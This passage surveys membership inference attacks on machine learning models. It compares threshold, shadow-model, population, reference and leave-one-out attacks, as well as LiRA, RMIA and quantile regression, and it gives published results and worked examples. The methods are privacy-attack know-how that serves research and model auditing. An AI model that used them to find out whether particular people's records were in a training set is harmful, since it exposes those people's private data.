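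Some pairs of datasets did not work at all. MNIST and a ten-class purchase dataset failed because their members and non-members did not form matching clusters. When Salem and colleagues compared their three attackers, they reported the second one's best result over the available shadow datasets. A real attacker could not pick the best dataset without already knowing some of the target's members.

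The third attacker trains no models and compares the target's largest probability for the record with a cut-off. No fixed cut-off, such as 50%, worked on every dataset, so the attacker queries the target with 1,000 random inputs, such as images with random pixels, and treats these as non-members. It then sets the cut-off so that 10% of these inputs have a largest probability above it. Salem and colleagues reported that this attacker did only slightly worse than the others, mainly in precision.

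If random inputs behaved like real non-members, the third attacker would wrongly flag about 10% of non-members. Jebreel and colleagues estimate from the published results that its false positive rate was roughly 24% on the location data, 43% on face photographs, 82% on the purchase data and 99% on MNIST. A real photograph outside the target's training set resembles the training data far more than random pixels do, and the target can classify it with high confidence.

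The false positive rate (FPR) can be high even when the attacker trains a shadow model. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) ran the attack on the top three probabilities with one shadow model and found FPRs between 53% and 60%.

### Simple metrics in place of the attack classifier

An attacker who trains an attack classifier must choose settings such as its size and learning rate, and a badly tuned classifier can make a target look safer than it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) proposes also applying thresholds to simple measurements of the target's output. The thresholds come from one shadow model, as in the procedure of Jayaraman and colleagues, but each class has its own threshold, chosen to separate the shadow model's members from its non-members as accurately as possible.

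One measurement is the probability given to the true label, which carries the same information as the loss. Another is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class. Entropy ignores the true label, so it treats a confident mistake like a confident correct answer. Song and Mittal therefore define a modified entropy, where p_y is the probability of the true label and the sum covers the other classes:

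modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) · log(p_y) − Σ p_i · log(1 − p_i)

Suppose a model with three classes gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The ordinary entropy is 0.11 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy is 0.0006 if the first class is correct and 8.4 if one of the others is. The attack labels a record a member if its modified entropy is at or below the cut-off for its class.

Song and Mittal ran these attacks on target models that other researchers had already attacked with classifiers. The table shows each attack's share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. The "correctness" attack labels every correctly classified record a member.

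| Target's data | Attack classifier | Correctness | True-label probability | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 100 classes | 67.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Texas hospitals | 63.0% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Locations | 81.1% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 78.1% |

Dropping the attack classifier lowered accuracy by half a point on the purchase data and three points on the location data, but raised it by about five points on the hospital records and six on CIFAR-100. Class-specific cut-offs account for part of the gains. On the hospital records, they raised the accuracy of the true-label attack from 64.7% to 67.8%.

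The difference was much larger on models with a defence. MemGuard adds noise to a model's outputs so that an attack classifier gives them a score of 0.5. It cut the accuracy of attack classifiers to about 50% on the location and hospital data, while Song and Mittal's attacks were right 69.1% and 74.2% of the time. The correctness rule alone did about as well, since MemGuard never changes the predicted class.

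The attack classifier's score is also a poor guide to how likely a record is to be a member. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found that raising the score threshold sometimes lowered the attack's precision. On three purchase models, Song and Mittal found that the scores typically differed from the actual share of members at each score by about 0.25. Their own estimate, which compares how common a record's modified entropy value is among the shadow model's members and non-members of the same class, had errors between 0.05 and 0.09.

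The score can still be useful if the attacker chooses a suitable cut-off. Jayaraman and colleagues re-ran Shokri and colleagues' attack with five shadow models. On Purchase-100X, the usual cut-off of 0.5 gave a PPV of 67% with equal numbers of members and non-members. Raising the cut-off to 0.80 to target an FPR of 1%, which the loss-threshold attack could not reach, gave a PPV of 72% but caught only about 3% of members. The highest PPV was 89% on the Texas hospital records and 92% on the news articles, both well above what the loss-threshold attack achieved. On CIFAR-100, the loss-threshold attack did better.

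Carlini and colleagues tested both kinds of shadow-model attack under the same conditions as the loss-threshold attack, using 256 shadow models whose training data partly overlapped with the target's. Shokri and colleagues' attack was about as accurate as the loss-threshold attack on CIFAR-10 (59.6%) and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100 (74.5%). At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100. Song and Mittal's attack identified 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as flagging records at random, and 1.4% on CIFAR-100.

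## What each threshold leaves unknown about non-members

To set a cut-off for a chosen false-positive rate, the attacker needs the non-member distribution, meaning the losses the record would have under models that never trained on it. The target model can't supply this distribution because it gives only one loss for the record, whether or not it trained on it. Every cut-off therefore depends on supposing that the record was not a member. Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, call this case counterfactual because the target may have trained on the record.

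Ye and colleagues define the cut-off c for a chosen FPR, α, as the α-percentile of the losses in that world:

P(loss of model θ on record z ≤ c) = α, if z is a non-member

Both θ and z are random here. The model θ could have come from any training set drawn from the population, and z could be any record. To estimate the percentile, the attacker collects the losses of many models on records they weren't trained on.

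The attacker does not have to vary both the record and the model to set a cut-off. A non-member had no influence on the model's training, so the record and the model are independent. A cut-off that flags 5% of non-members on each model flags 5% overall, and so does one that flags each record on 5% of the models trained without it. Many cut-offs therefore meet the same 5% target but catch different members. They differ in how much of the actual case, this record and this model, the attacker keeps fixed when supposing that the record is a non-member.

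Ye and colleagues object to the rule of Yeom and colleagues, which sets the cut-off at the average training loss. That average describes only members, so an attacker who wants a false positive rate of 5% cannot use it to work out how far to move the cut-off. The attacker could find the right position by trying every one, but only with the losses of known non-members. The theoretical argument for one constant cut-off does not specify the constant's value.

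### Five cut-offs

Ye and colleagues list what affects an attack's errors besides the model's leakage. The attacker may be unsure about the population, the training algorithm or the other records in the training set, and the attack may ignore what is particular about the record or the model. An audit should measure only the leakage, so Ye and colleagues try to remove the other influences. They compare five attacks that do this to different degrees, all of which check the target model's loss on the record against a cut-off.

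| Attack | Held fixed | Source of the non-member losses | What the attacker needs besides the target's loss on the record | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (shadow) | The label | Other records, on shadow models | Population data and the training procedure | One set for all records and all similar targets |
| P (population) | The target model | Other records, on the target | Population data | None |
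| R (reference) | The record | The same record, on models trained without it | Population data and the training procedure | One set for all similar targets and all records left out of it |
| D (distillation) | The record and, roughly, the target | The same record, on imitations of the target | As for R, plus the target's probabilities on population data | One set per target |
| L (leave-one-out) | The record and the rest of the training set | The same record, on models retrained without it | Every other training record and the training procedure | One set per record |

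Attack S is a version of Shokri and colleagues' attack that uses only the loss. The attacker trains shadow models on samples of population data, runs fresh population records through them and groups the losses by class. The α-percentile of each class's losses is the cut-off for that class. Training the shadow models takes a lot of computing, but once the attacker has the cut-offs, each test takes one query.

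For Attack P, the attacker runs the population records through the target and sets the cut-off at the percentile of their losses. Genomics researchers had used the same idea, and Ye and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to machine learning models. The attacker needs no knowledge of the architecture, but the population records must be non-members. If some of them were in the training set, their low losses lower the cut-off, and the attack misses members it could have caught.

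Attack R instead keeps the record fixed and varies the model. The attacker trains many reference models on population data that excludes the record, computes each model's loss on it, and uses the α-percentile of those losses as that record's cut-off. The number of reference models limits how low an FPR the attacker can aim for, since an attacker with 29 losses cannot tell where the lowest 1% begins. Ye and colleagues get around this by smoothing, either interpolating between losses or fitting a bell curve to transformed losses. They tried four smoothing methods in each setting and reported whichever worked best, a choice that a real attacker could not make without knowing some members. According to Jebreel and colleagues, Attack R finds few members at low FPRs when the attacker can train only about two reference models.

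Reference models trained on random samples show how a typical model performs on the record, but the target may not be typical. Attack D tries to correct for this with distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The attacker draws population records, replaces their labels with the target's predicted probabilities, and trains new models on the result. These models should behave like the target, but without what it learned from the record itself. Because each target needs its own distilled models, Ye and colleagues tested Attack D on only three targets, compared with ten for the attacks that need less computation.

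Attack L is the ideal that Attack D approximates. The attacker retrains the model many times on every training record except the one being tested, so only the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters, still varies. The attacker must know the rest of the training set and train a new set of models for each record tested. Ye and colleagues consider the first requirement perfectly acceptable for an auditor, but an outsider will almost never meet it. For very large models, even an auditor may be unable to pay for the retraining, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) argues that FPR estimates made without it are unsound.

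Attack P is designed to keep the false positive rate at 5% only on average over all non-members, whereas Attacks R, D and L are designed to keep it at 5% for each record. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) calls a test "marginal" if it uses one cut-off for all records and "conditional" if it uses a separate cut-off for each record.

### An invented example

For simplicity, suppose all records have the same label. The attacker uses the natural logarithm of the loss, because raw losses cluster near zero. On the shadow models, the log-losses of non-members follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five percent of that distribution lies below −1.645, so Attack S sets its threshold there. A log-loss of −1.645 is a loss of 0.19, which means the model gives the true label a probability of about 82%.

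The attacker now tests a target whose non-members have log-losses centred on −1 instead of 0, perhaps because the developer had more training data than the attacker assumed. About 26% of these non-members fall below −1.645, five times the intended rate. On a second target, whose non-members are centred on 1, only 0.4% do, so the attacker makes few false accusations but misses members that a higher cut-off would have caught. The attacker cannot detect either error from the shadow models. Attack P avoids both because it sets its cut-off from the target's own losses. The cut-off is −2.645 on the first target and −0.645 on the second, and the FPR is 5% on each.

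An attacker who knows the target's own loss distribution still doesn't know how losses differ between records. Suppose the target matches the shadow models exactly, so that Attacks S and P both set the cut-off at −1.645 and the average FPR is 5%. On models that never trained on it, one easy record has log-losses centred on −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its log-loss falls below the cut-off 76% of the time, so the attacker will probably call it a member whether or not it was one.

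Models that have not trained on a hard record have log-losses on it centred on 2, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The target's log-loss on the record is −0.5, five standard deviations below that centre. A model that had not trained on the record would have a log-loss that low about three times in ten million. Yet both attacks call the record a non-member, because −0.5 is above the threshold of −1.645. The 5% false-positive rate is an average over non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members most of the time and others that it almost never does.

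Attack R sets a cut-off of −2.82 for the easy record and 1.18 for the hard record. When the easy record is a non-member, the attack flags it as a member 5% of the time. It easily identifies the hard record as a member.

Attack R's cut-off does not account for how this target differs from other models. Suppose the target's training set contained several records similar to the easy one. Models retrained on that set without the easy record would give it log-losses with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. On this target, Attack R's cut-off of −2.82 has an FPR of about 14% for the easy record. Attack L would put the cut-off at −2.99 because it retrains on those same similar records. Attack D's cut-off would approach −2.99 only to the extent that its imitation models reproduced the target's lower losses on such records.

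### The purchase experiment

Ye and colleagues tested the attacks on the 100-class purchase data, using networks trained on 5,000 records each. The networks were badly overfit, with 99.5% accuracy on training records and 65.4% on unseen ones. Attacks S, R and D each used 999 models, and Attack P used 1,000 population records per class and no extra models. The table shows the share of members that each attack found.

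| Attack | At an FPR of 5% | At an FPR of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| D | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| L | 81.6% | 96.8% |

At a 5% FPR, Attacks S and P found barely more than the 5% of members an attacker would find by flagging records at random. At a 30% FPR, they did much better. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that the lowest losses belong mostly to easy records, whether or not they are members.

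Attacks S and P also gave the same answer for 97% of members at the lower FPR. However, both attacks called more than nine in ten members non-members, and two unrelated attacks that did so would agree about 88% of the time. The overlap among the flagged members is better evidence that the attacks are similar. If each attack flagged 33 of 500 members, as the percentages suggest, they had about 26 in common.

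Measuring the non-member distribution on the target itself, instead of on 999 shadow models, thus gained the attacker almost nothing, while fixing the record tripled the number of members found at an FPR of 5%. When targets share a training recipe, uncertainty about the record hurts the attack more than uncertainty about the model. Ye and colleagues drew the targets and the shadow models from one pool of networks with the same architecture, settings and training set size. In terms of the invented example, every target's non-members were centred near 0, so Attack P had no shift to correct. The shift may be large on a target that someone else trained differently, and this experiment does not measure how much Attack P would gain there.

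Even here, Attack P has a practical advantage over Attack S, because it did as well without training any models. But 1,000 records per class adds up to far more than the target's 5,000 training records, and an outsider may not have that many.

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison in other settings and reported the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher membership score than a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

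| Data and training set size | Accuracy, training / unseen | S | P | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 5,000 | 99.5% / 65.4% | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| Purchases, 10,000 | 100% / 75.5% | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 97.4% / 68.2% | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 97.9% / 20.4% | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 98.6% / 97.1% | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.551 | 0.544 |

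Attacks S and P never differ by more than 0.002 in these rows. How much the attacker gains by setting a separate cut-off for each record depends on the target. On CIFAR-100, where the networks misclassified four in five unseen images, the losses of members and non-members were so different that any cut-off would work. On MNIST, where the networks barely overfit, shared cut-offs did no better than guessing and per-record cut-offs did slightly better.

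Ye and colleagues also trained purchase networks on only 2,500 records. These networks varied more from one to the next, and Attack P scored 0.818 to Attack S's 0.800. Attack P's lead would be expected if fixing the model matters more when models differ, but the gap is smaller than the variation between targets. On CIFAR-10 networks trained on 2,500 images, Attack S was slightly ahead.

When Ye and colleagues increased the number of extra models from 10 to 200, the AUC of Attacks R and D, which hold the record fixed, rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of Attack S rose only slightly. Each shadow model gives Attack S losses on many records, but a reference model adds only one loss to the distribution for the record in question.

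### How far ahead is the ideal attack?

The largest jump in the purchase results is from Attack R to Attack L, which found four times as many members at an FPR of 5%. The only difference is that Attack L uses the target's actual companion records instead of random ones. Taken at face value, this means most of Attack R's misses come from not knowing the rest of the training set. Attack D, which was meant to recover that information from the target's outputs, had a higher AUC than Attack R but found slightly fewer members at an FPR of 5%.

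Other evidence suggests that a record's risk depends on the other records in the training set. Ye and colleagues found that the vulnerability of individual high-risk records seemed to depend on which similar records were also in the training set. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured the effect by evaluating attacks in two ways. The usual way redraws the training set for each test model. Their alternative keeps the target model's actual training set and varies only the starting parameters and whether the record in question is included.

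The usual evaluation missed 94% of the records that the alternative rated high-risk for a synthetic data generator trained on census records, and 40% for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Guépin and colleagues also gave an attacker the rest of the training set, which raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792.

Ye and colleagues distinguish the two evaluations by what the challenger redraws in the membership game. One measures a training procedure's average leakage, and the other measures the risk to one record. The challenger can also fix the model, so that a developer can measure how much that model leaks before releasing it. If the challenger instead fixes the record and the rest of the training set, only the randomness of training is left. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn in that last game, and Attack L is designed for it.

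Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) later found a much smaller lead for Attack L in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, where they ran it on 1,000 purchase records with 100 retrained models for each. The attack identified 23.4% of members at an FPR of about 5% and 66.8% at about 30%. Its AUC was 0.737, below the 0.767 of LiRA, which does not need to know the other training records but also uses models trained on the record. Different targets may explain part of the gap, since Suri and colleagues attacked smaller networks that classified 84% of unseen records correctly, and these probably changed less when one record was added or removed.

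Attack L is also ideal only among attacks that use just the loss. Suri and colleagues dispute Sablayrolles and colleagues' conclusion that access to the parameters gives no further advantage, and show that it relies on an assumption about training that does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. They built an attack that uses the parameters to estimate how strongly the record influenced the model and whether it moved the parameters in the same direction as the other training records.

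This attack needs no extra models, but like Attack L, it needs all the other training records. Its AUC in the same test was 0.791. On networks trained on 80,000 purchase records, it found 7.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. On images it was sometimes worse than LiRA.

### The chosen rate and the real one

The disagreement over Attack L may also arise because the FPR an attacker chooses is not always the FPR that results. Suri and colleagues compared attacks at the rates they actually produced. In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues set every cut-off for a nominal 30% FPR and checked the result on 500 non-members. Attacks S, P and R flagged about 34% of them, but Attack D flagged 63% and Attack L flagged 59%, so the non-member worlds used by D and L gave the records higher losses than the targets did. In the final version, the share of members found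 at 30% fell from 99.2% to 78.0% for Attack D but was still 96.8% for Attack L. Attack L's lead may therefore come with many more false alarms than the nominal rate implies.

Nguyen and colleagues found errors in both directions when they attacked a model that answers questions about images of business documents. With the cut-off set for a false positive rate of 3%, Attack P flagged no members or non-members. This suggests that the held-out documents used to set the cut-off were easier for the model than the ones under test.

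Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, LIBRA, trains one reference model and uses snapshots from the end of its training to generate 15 variants, which stand in for separately trained reference models. With a target FPR of 3%, it identified 62% of members but flagged 12.7% of non-members. The variants give roughly the right centre for a record's non-member losses, but they are too similar, so the estimated spread is too narrow and the cut-off is too close to the centre. Making the variants differ more lowered the FPR to 9%. Even when the spread matched that of separately trained models, the FPR stayed above 3%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the assumption that the tail of the distribution follows a bell curve.

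## Calibrating the test to a single record

A cut-off shared by all records ignores how hard each record is to predict, so the attacker needs a cut-off based on the distribution of that record's loss across models not trained on it. Attack R estimates this distribution by training many models without the record. Other methods extract more information from such models, or replace some or all of them with population data or similar records.

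### Subtracting the difficulty

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, train one or more reference models on data from the same source as the target's and compare losses on the record:

calibrated score = average loss of the reference models − loss of the target model

A high score suggests membership. Models have a loss of about 3 on the strange ship from earlier if they haven't trained on it and 0.05 if they have. The ship scores 2.95 if it is a member and about 0 if it isn't. The typical ship scores about 0.0005 as a member and 0 as a non-member, so it no longer ranks as the most likely member just because its loss is low.

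The attacker needs population data and enough knowledge of the training procedure to build a comparable model. Watson and colleagues mostly used a single reference model. To pick a cut-off, they split their own data in half and treated one half as members. The best cut-off was often barely above zero, such as 0.0001, and they suggest this as a default.

Calibration raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a small set of German credit records. On CIFAR-100, where the target model was badly overfit, the AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.903. The attack's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.1% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100, although the paper describes calibrated attacks as on par or better in almost all settings.

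Subtraction corrects for the centre of the non-member distribution but ignores its spread. Suppose that reference models average a loss of 3 on a hard photograph, but individual models range from 1 to 5. A target that never trained on the photograph could easily have a loss of 1.5. The photograph's calibrated score would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, or 3,000 times the score of the typical ship as a member. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found this kind of error, with calibration raising the scores of many non-members with medium or large losses, which the plain loss would have classified correctly. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) trains a classifier on the plain score, the calibrated score, the label and information about neighbouring records.

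An attacker with the target's parameters can make a reference model without training one from scratch. Watson and colleagues continued training a copy of the target on other data until it had partly forgotten its original training records, then used the copy as the reference model. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.731 for one trained from scratch.

### LiRA

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues estimates the spread as well as the centre, for members as well as non-members. For one record, it works as follows.

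1. Draw many training sets from population data. Train one shadow model on each set with the record added (an IN model) and one without it (an OUT model).
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence p, the probability it gives to the record's true label, and convert p to a score, log(p/(1−p)).
3. Compute the mean and variance of the IN scores, and separately of the OUT scores. Each pair defines a bell curve.
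4. Query the target model with the record and convert its confidence to a score in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve. The result is the likelihood ratio, and a large ratio points to membership.

Step 2 puts the loss on a more convenient scale without losing information. Confidences cluster near 1 and losses near 0, so neither follows a bell curve. On the new scale, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and the scores of many models on one record are roughly bell-shaped. Carlini and colleagues found that rounding errors spoil the formula when p is very close to 1, so they instead compute log p minus the log of the sum of the other classes' probabilities, which requires the target's full output.

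Step 5 relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that, for a given false-positive rate, no test catches more members than one that puts a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. This holds when the ratio is computed from the true distributions, which LiRA only approximates with one score per model and two fitted curves.

#### One confidence, two conclusions

Suppose the target gives the true labels of two records a confidence of 0.99, a score of 4.6 for each. For record A, the OUT scores have a mean of 2 and the IN scores a mean of 5. For record B, the means are 5 and 5.5. All four curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the likelihood ratio is

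ratio = exp( ((score − OUT mean)² − (score − IN mean)²) / 2 )

For record A, the likelihood ratio is exp((2.6² − 0.4²)/2), or about 27, so the target's confidence is about 27 times as likely if the record was a member as if it was not. For record B, the ratio is exp((0.4² − 0.9²)/2), or about 0.7, which is weak evidence against membership. A loss-threshold attack cannot separate these records because their losses are the same.

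To turn the ratio into a probability of membership, the attacker must combine it with π, the share of members among the records tested. With a ratio of 27, record A has about a 96% probability of being a member if half of those records are members, and about 21% if 1% are.

#### With or without the record

The procedure above is the online form of LiRA. The attacker must have the record before training the shadow models, because half of them have to be trained on it. This suits an auditor who holds a whole dataset and can place each record in a random half of the shadow training sets. Carlini and colleagues tested all the CIFAR-10 images this way with one set of 256 models. An outsider who later obtains a new record has to train new models.

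The offline form uses only OUT models, so the attacker can train them in advance and test any record that was not in their training data. Without an IN curve to form a ratio, the attacker calculates how often a non-member would score as high as the target did. As Jebreel and Sánchez describe the rule, the attacker calls the record a member if that probability is below the chosen FPR. Record A's score is 2.6 standard deviations above its OUT mean, which happens to about 0.5% of non-members, so it counts as a member at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. For record B the probability is about 66%.

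Without the IN models, the attacker lacks information about how far training on the record would have moved its score. Suppose the target scored each record at the point that only 1% of non-members exceed, which is 4.33 for record A and 7.33 for record B. Under the offline test, the two scores are equally strong evidence of membership. The online ratios are about 12 for A and 3 for B. B's ratio is lower because membership raises its score by only half a standard deviation, which does little to explain an unusually high score.

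Both forms need the true label, population data and a good guess at the training procedure, but none of the target's training data. In the main experiments the shadow training sets overlapped the target's, but the attack did equally well in a test with no overlap.

#### The original results

Carlini and colleagues ran online LiRA in 2021 against CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 92% accuracy on unseen images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of members, compared with 2.2% for the best of eight earlier attacks. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 27.6% and 7.4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA identified 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10. If a tenth of the tested CIFAR-10 records are members, about 90% of the records LiRA flags are members at the 0.1% rate, and more than 99% are at the 0.001% rate. Carlini and colleagues set the thresholds for these rates knowing which records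 were members.

They also added the parts of the attack one at a time. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members found at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Parts in use | OUT models only | IN and OUT models |
|---|---|---|
| One loss cut-off for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A cut-off for each record | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| + the score log(p/(1−p)) | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| + fitted bell curves | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| + several queries per image | 7.1% | 8.4% |

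The 1.3% result comes from difficulty calibration, and the 1.7% result comes from the per-record attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues, which sets the cut-off midway between the IN and OUT means. The attack without IN models gained most from changing the scale, while the attack with IN models gained most from the fitted curves, which allow for differences in spread.

Developers usually train image classifiers on flipped and shifted copies of each image as well as the original, so the attacker in the last row queries the target with such copies too. In the online attack, two queries gave 7.5% and 18 gave 8.4%, with no further gain from all 162 possible copies.

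### How many shadow models?

Training one CIFAR-10 model took Carlini and colleagues six minutes, so 256 of them took about 26 hours of computing. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used only 64 models. An auditor can use the same models to test every record in a dataset and to attack several targets that share a training procedure. The computation is a greater burden for an outsider interested in a few people, or for the secure research environments described in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026), which may have to screen many models before release.

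LiRA's success deteriorated quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models and improved little with more. With eight models, an attacker has four IN scores and four OUT scores for each record, too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. An estimate from four draws from a normal distribution is less than half the true standard deviation about one time in five. About 2% of non-members score at least two standard deviations above their OUT mean. With such a low estimate, they appear to be more than four above it, where a non-member would almost never be.

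With few shadow models, it is better to estimate a separate mean for each record but share one variance among all members and another among all non-members. With many models, per-record variances work slightly better. At 1,024 models, the attack found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members with per-record variances and 7.9% with shared ones. The published LiRA code switches from shared to per-record variances at 64 models.

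Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. His attack, BaVarIA, blends the shared variance with the record's own:

variance used = (ν · shared variance + n · the record's own variance) / (ν + n)

Here n is the number of IN or OUT models, and ν sets the weight of the shared variance, measured in models. The full formula adds a term for how far the record's mean lies from the average. With few models, the estimate stays near the shared variance, and as n grows it approaches the record's own variance. Brännvall tested BaVarIA on 12 combinations of dataset and network. One version matched or beat LiRA on average with 16 or more models. Without IN models, BaVarIA beat offline LiRA on 10 of the 12 combinations.

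### RMIA: few models and a pool of population data

The Robust Membership Inference Attack, or RMIA, uses population data to make up for having few reference models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ask whether the target favours the record more than it favours other records that it did not train on. For each record, they compute

r = target's confidence / average confidence of the reference models

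and the membership score is the share of population records whose r, multiplied by a constant γ of at least 1, is no higher than the r of the record under test.

Suppose the target model gives a record a confidence of 0.99 and the reference models average 0.70, so r is 1.41. If 97% of population records have a lower r, then with γ set to 1 the score is 0.97. A non-member is another record from the population, so only 5% of non-members should score above 0.95. The attacker can therefore aim for an FPR of 5% by setting the cut-off at 0.95, without knowing any members.

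That holds if the population records are non-members and resemble the records under test. In their main experiments, Zarifzadeh and colleagues used all of the target's non-members as the population, and an outsider could not identify those records. But they needed far fewer. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.587 with 25 population records, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000.

The average in r should include equal numbers of models trained with the record (IN) and without it (OUT). In the offline version, the attacker trains only OUT models and estimates the IN average as a · (OUT average) + (1 − a), where a is a constant the attacker supplies. If a is 0.5, an OUT average of 0.60 gives an IN average of 0.80 and an overall average of 0.70, as in the example.

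The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Zarifzadeh and colleagues. Each cell gives the AUC and the share of members found at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Extra models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532, 0.5% | – | 0.686, 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.544, 0.7% | 0.640, 0.8% | 0.701, 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.546, 1.0% | 0.670, 1.4% | 0.710, 2.9% |
| 127 | 0.552, 1.4% | – | 0.717, 4.2% |
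| 254 | – | 0.720, 3.4% | 0.723, 4.3% (online) |

With four models, offline RMIA found twice as many members as online LiRA and three times as many as offline LiRA. It is clearly the better choice for an attacker who can train only a few models, and the attacker does not need the record before training them.

#### Which is stronger?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues found little difference between RMIA and online LiRA on CIFAR-100 with 254 models, although they claim that RMIA beats LiRA at any budget. LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.915 to 0.910. At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA found 10.9% of members and RMIA found 11.4%, a gap well within the variation between targets.

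Brännvall explains why the better attack might depend on the number of shadow models. He shows that RMIA and LiRA are two ends of one family. RMIA estimates a single centre for each record from all the shadow models pooled, while LiRA estimates two means and two variances. The extra estimates capture more about the record but need more models to be reliable. On all 12 of his test combinations, the simpler attacks generally found more members at low FPRs with eight shadow models, and the more complex ones did with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models.

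Other comparisons mostly agree. On classifiers adapted from existing models, *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that RMIA was steadier with few shadow models but never did better than LiRA. Both attacks levelled off from about 64 shadow models. On language models, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that RMIA did better with 4 to 16 reference models, and LiRA did better with one or two or with more than 16.

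When γ is 1, RMIA scores a record by the rank of its r among the population's r values, so it orders the tested records the same way r alone would. Brännvall cites a proof that RMIA is then equivalent to an attack that compares the target model's loss with a pooled average from the reference models, which is close to difficulty calibration. The population data give the attacker an estimate of the FPR. RMIA's advantage over LiRA with few reference models comes from having fewer numbers to estimate.

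Researchers also disagree about how well offline LiRA works. Carlini and colleagues reported that at an FPR of 0.1% it found at most 20% fewer members than the online attack. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results using the same code. With 127 models, they measured an AUC of 0.552, below the 0.582 of Attack P, which trains no models. They add that two earlier papers also show the discrepancy, although Shokri co-wrote one of those as well as theirs. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that different starting parameters or ways of splitting the data may be responsible. Until this is settled, an attacker who cannot train IN models should not rely on Carlini and colleagues' offline figures.

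### Quantile regression: no shadow models

In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023), Bertran, Tang and colleagues train a model to predict each record's cut-off from the record itself.

1. Collect records from the population that the target did not train on.
2. Query the target with each and record how strongly it favours the true label over the likeliest alternative.
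3. Choose an FPR, α, and train a second model to predict, from a record's features, the level that only a share α of similar non-members exceed.
4. Call a new record a member if the target's score on it reaches the predicted level.

Step 3 trains the second model to minimise a loss that penalises low and high predictions unequally. If α is 1%, a prediction that is too low is penalised 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the level that 1% of scores exceed. Bertran and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser has an FPR of α over the whole population, and also within any group of records for which the model can shift its predictions separately. The proof does not establish the FPR for an individual record.

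The attacker can use any architecture for the second model and does not need to know the target's. The non-member scores come from the target itself, as in Attack P, but the cut-off varies with the record. The attacker does need many known non-members. The CIFAR experiments used 25,000 images, and the largest experiment used half of ImageNet's training images.

Bertran and colleagues report precision on equal numbers of members and non-members at an FPR of 0.1%. The table shows their figures converted to the share of members found.

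| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, 2 shadow models | 0.5% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| LiRA, 8 shadow models | 1.5% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| Quantile regression | 0.2% | 0.6% | 27.7% |

Quantile regression did much better on ImageNet but worse than just two shadow models on both smaller datasets. Shadow models also take little computing to train on small datasets. Quantile regression on CIFAR took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, or four hours including the search for good settings. At six minutes per model, four hours is enough to train about 40 CIFAR models. On ImageNet, quantile regression took 16 hours, or 128 with the search.

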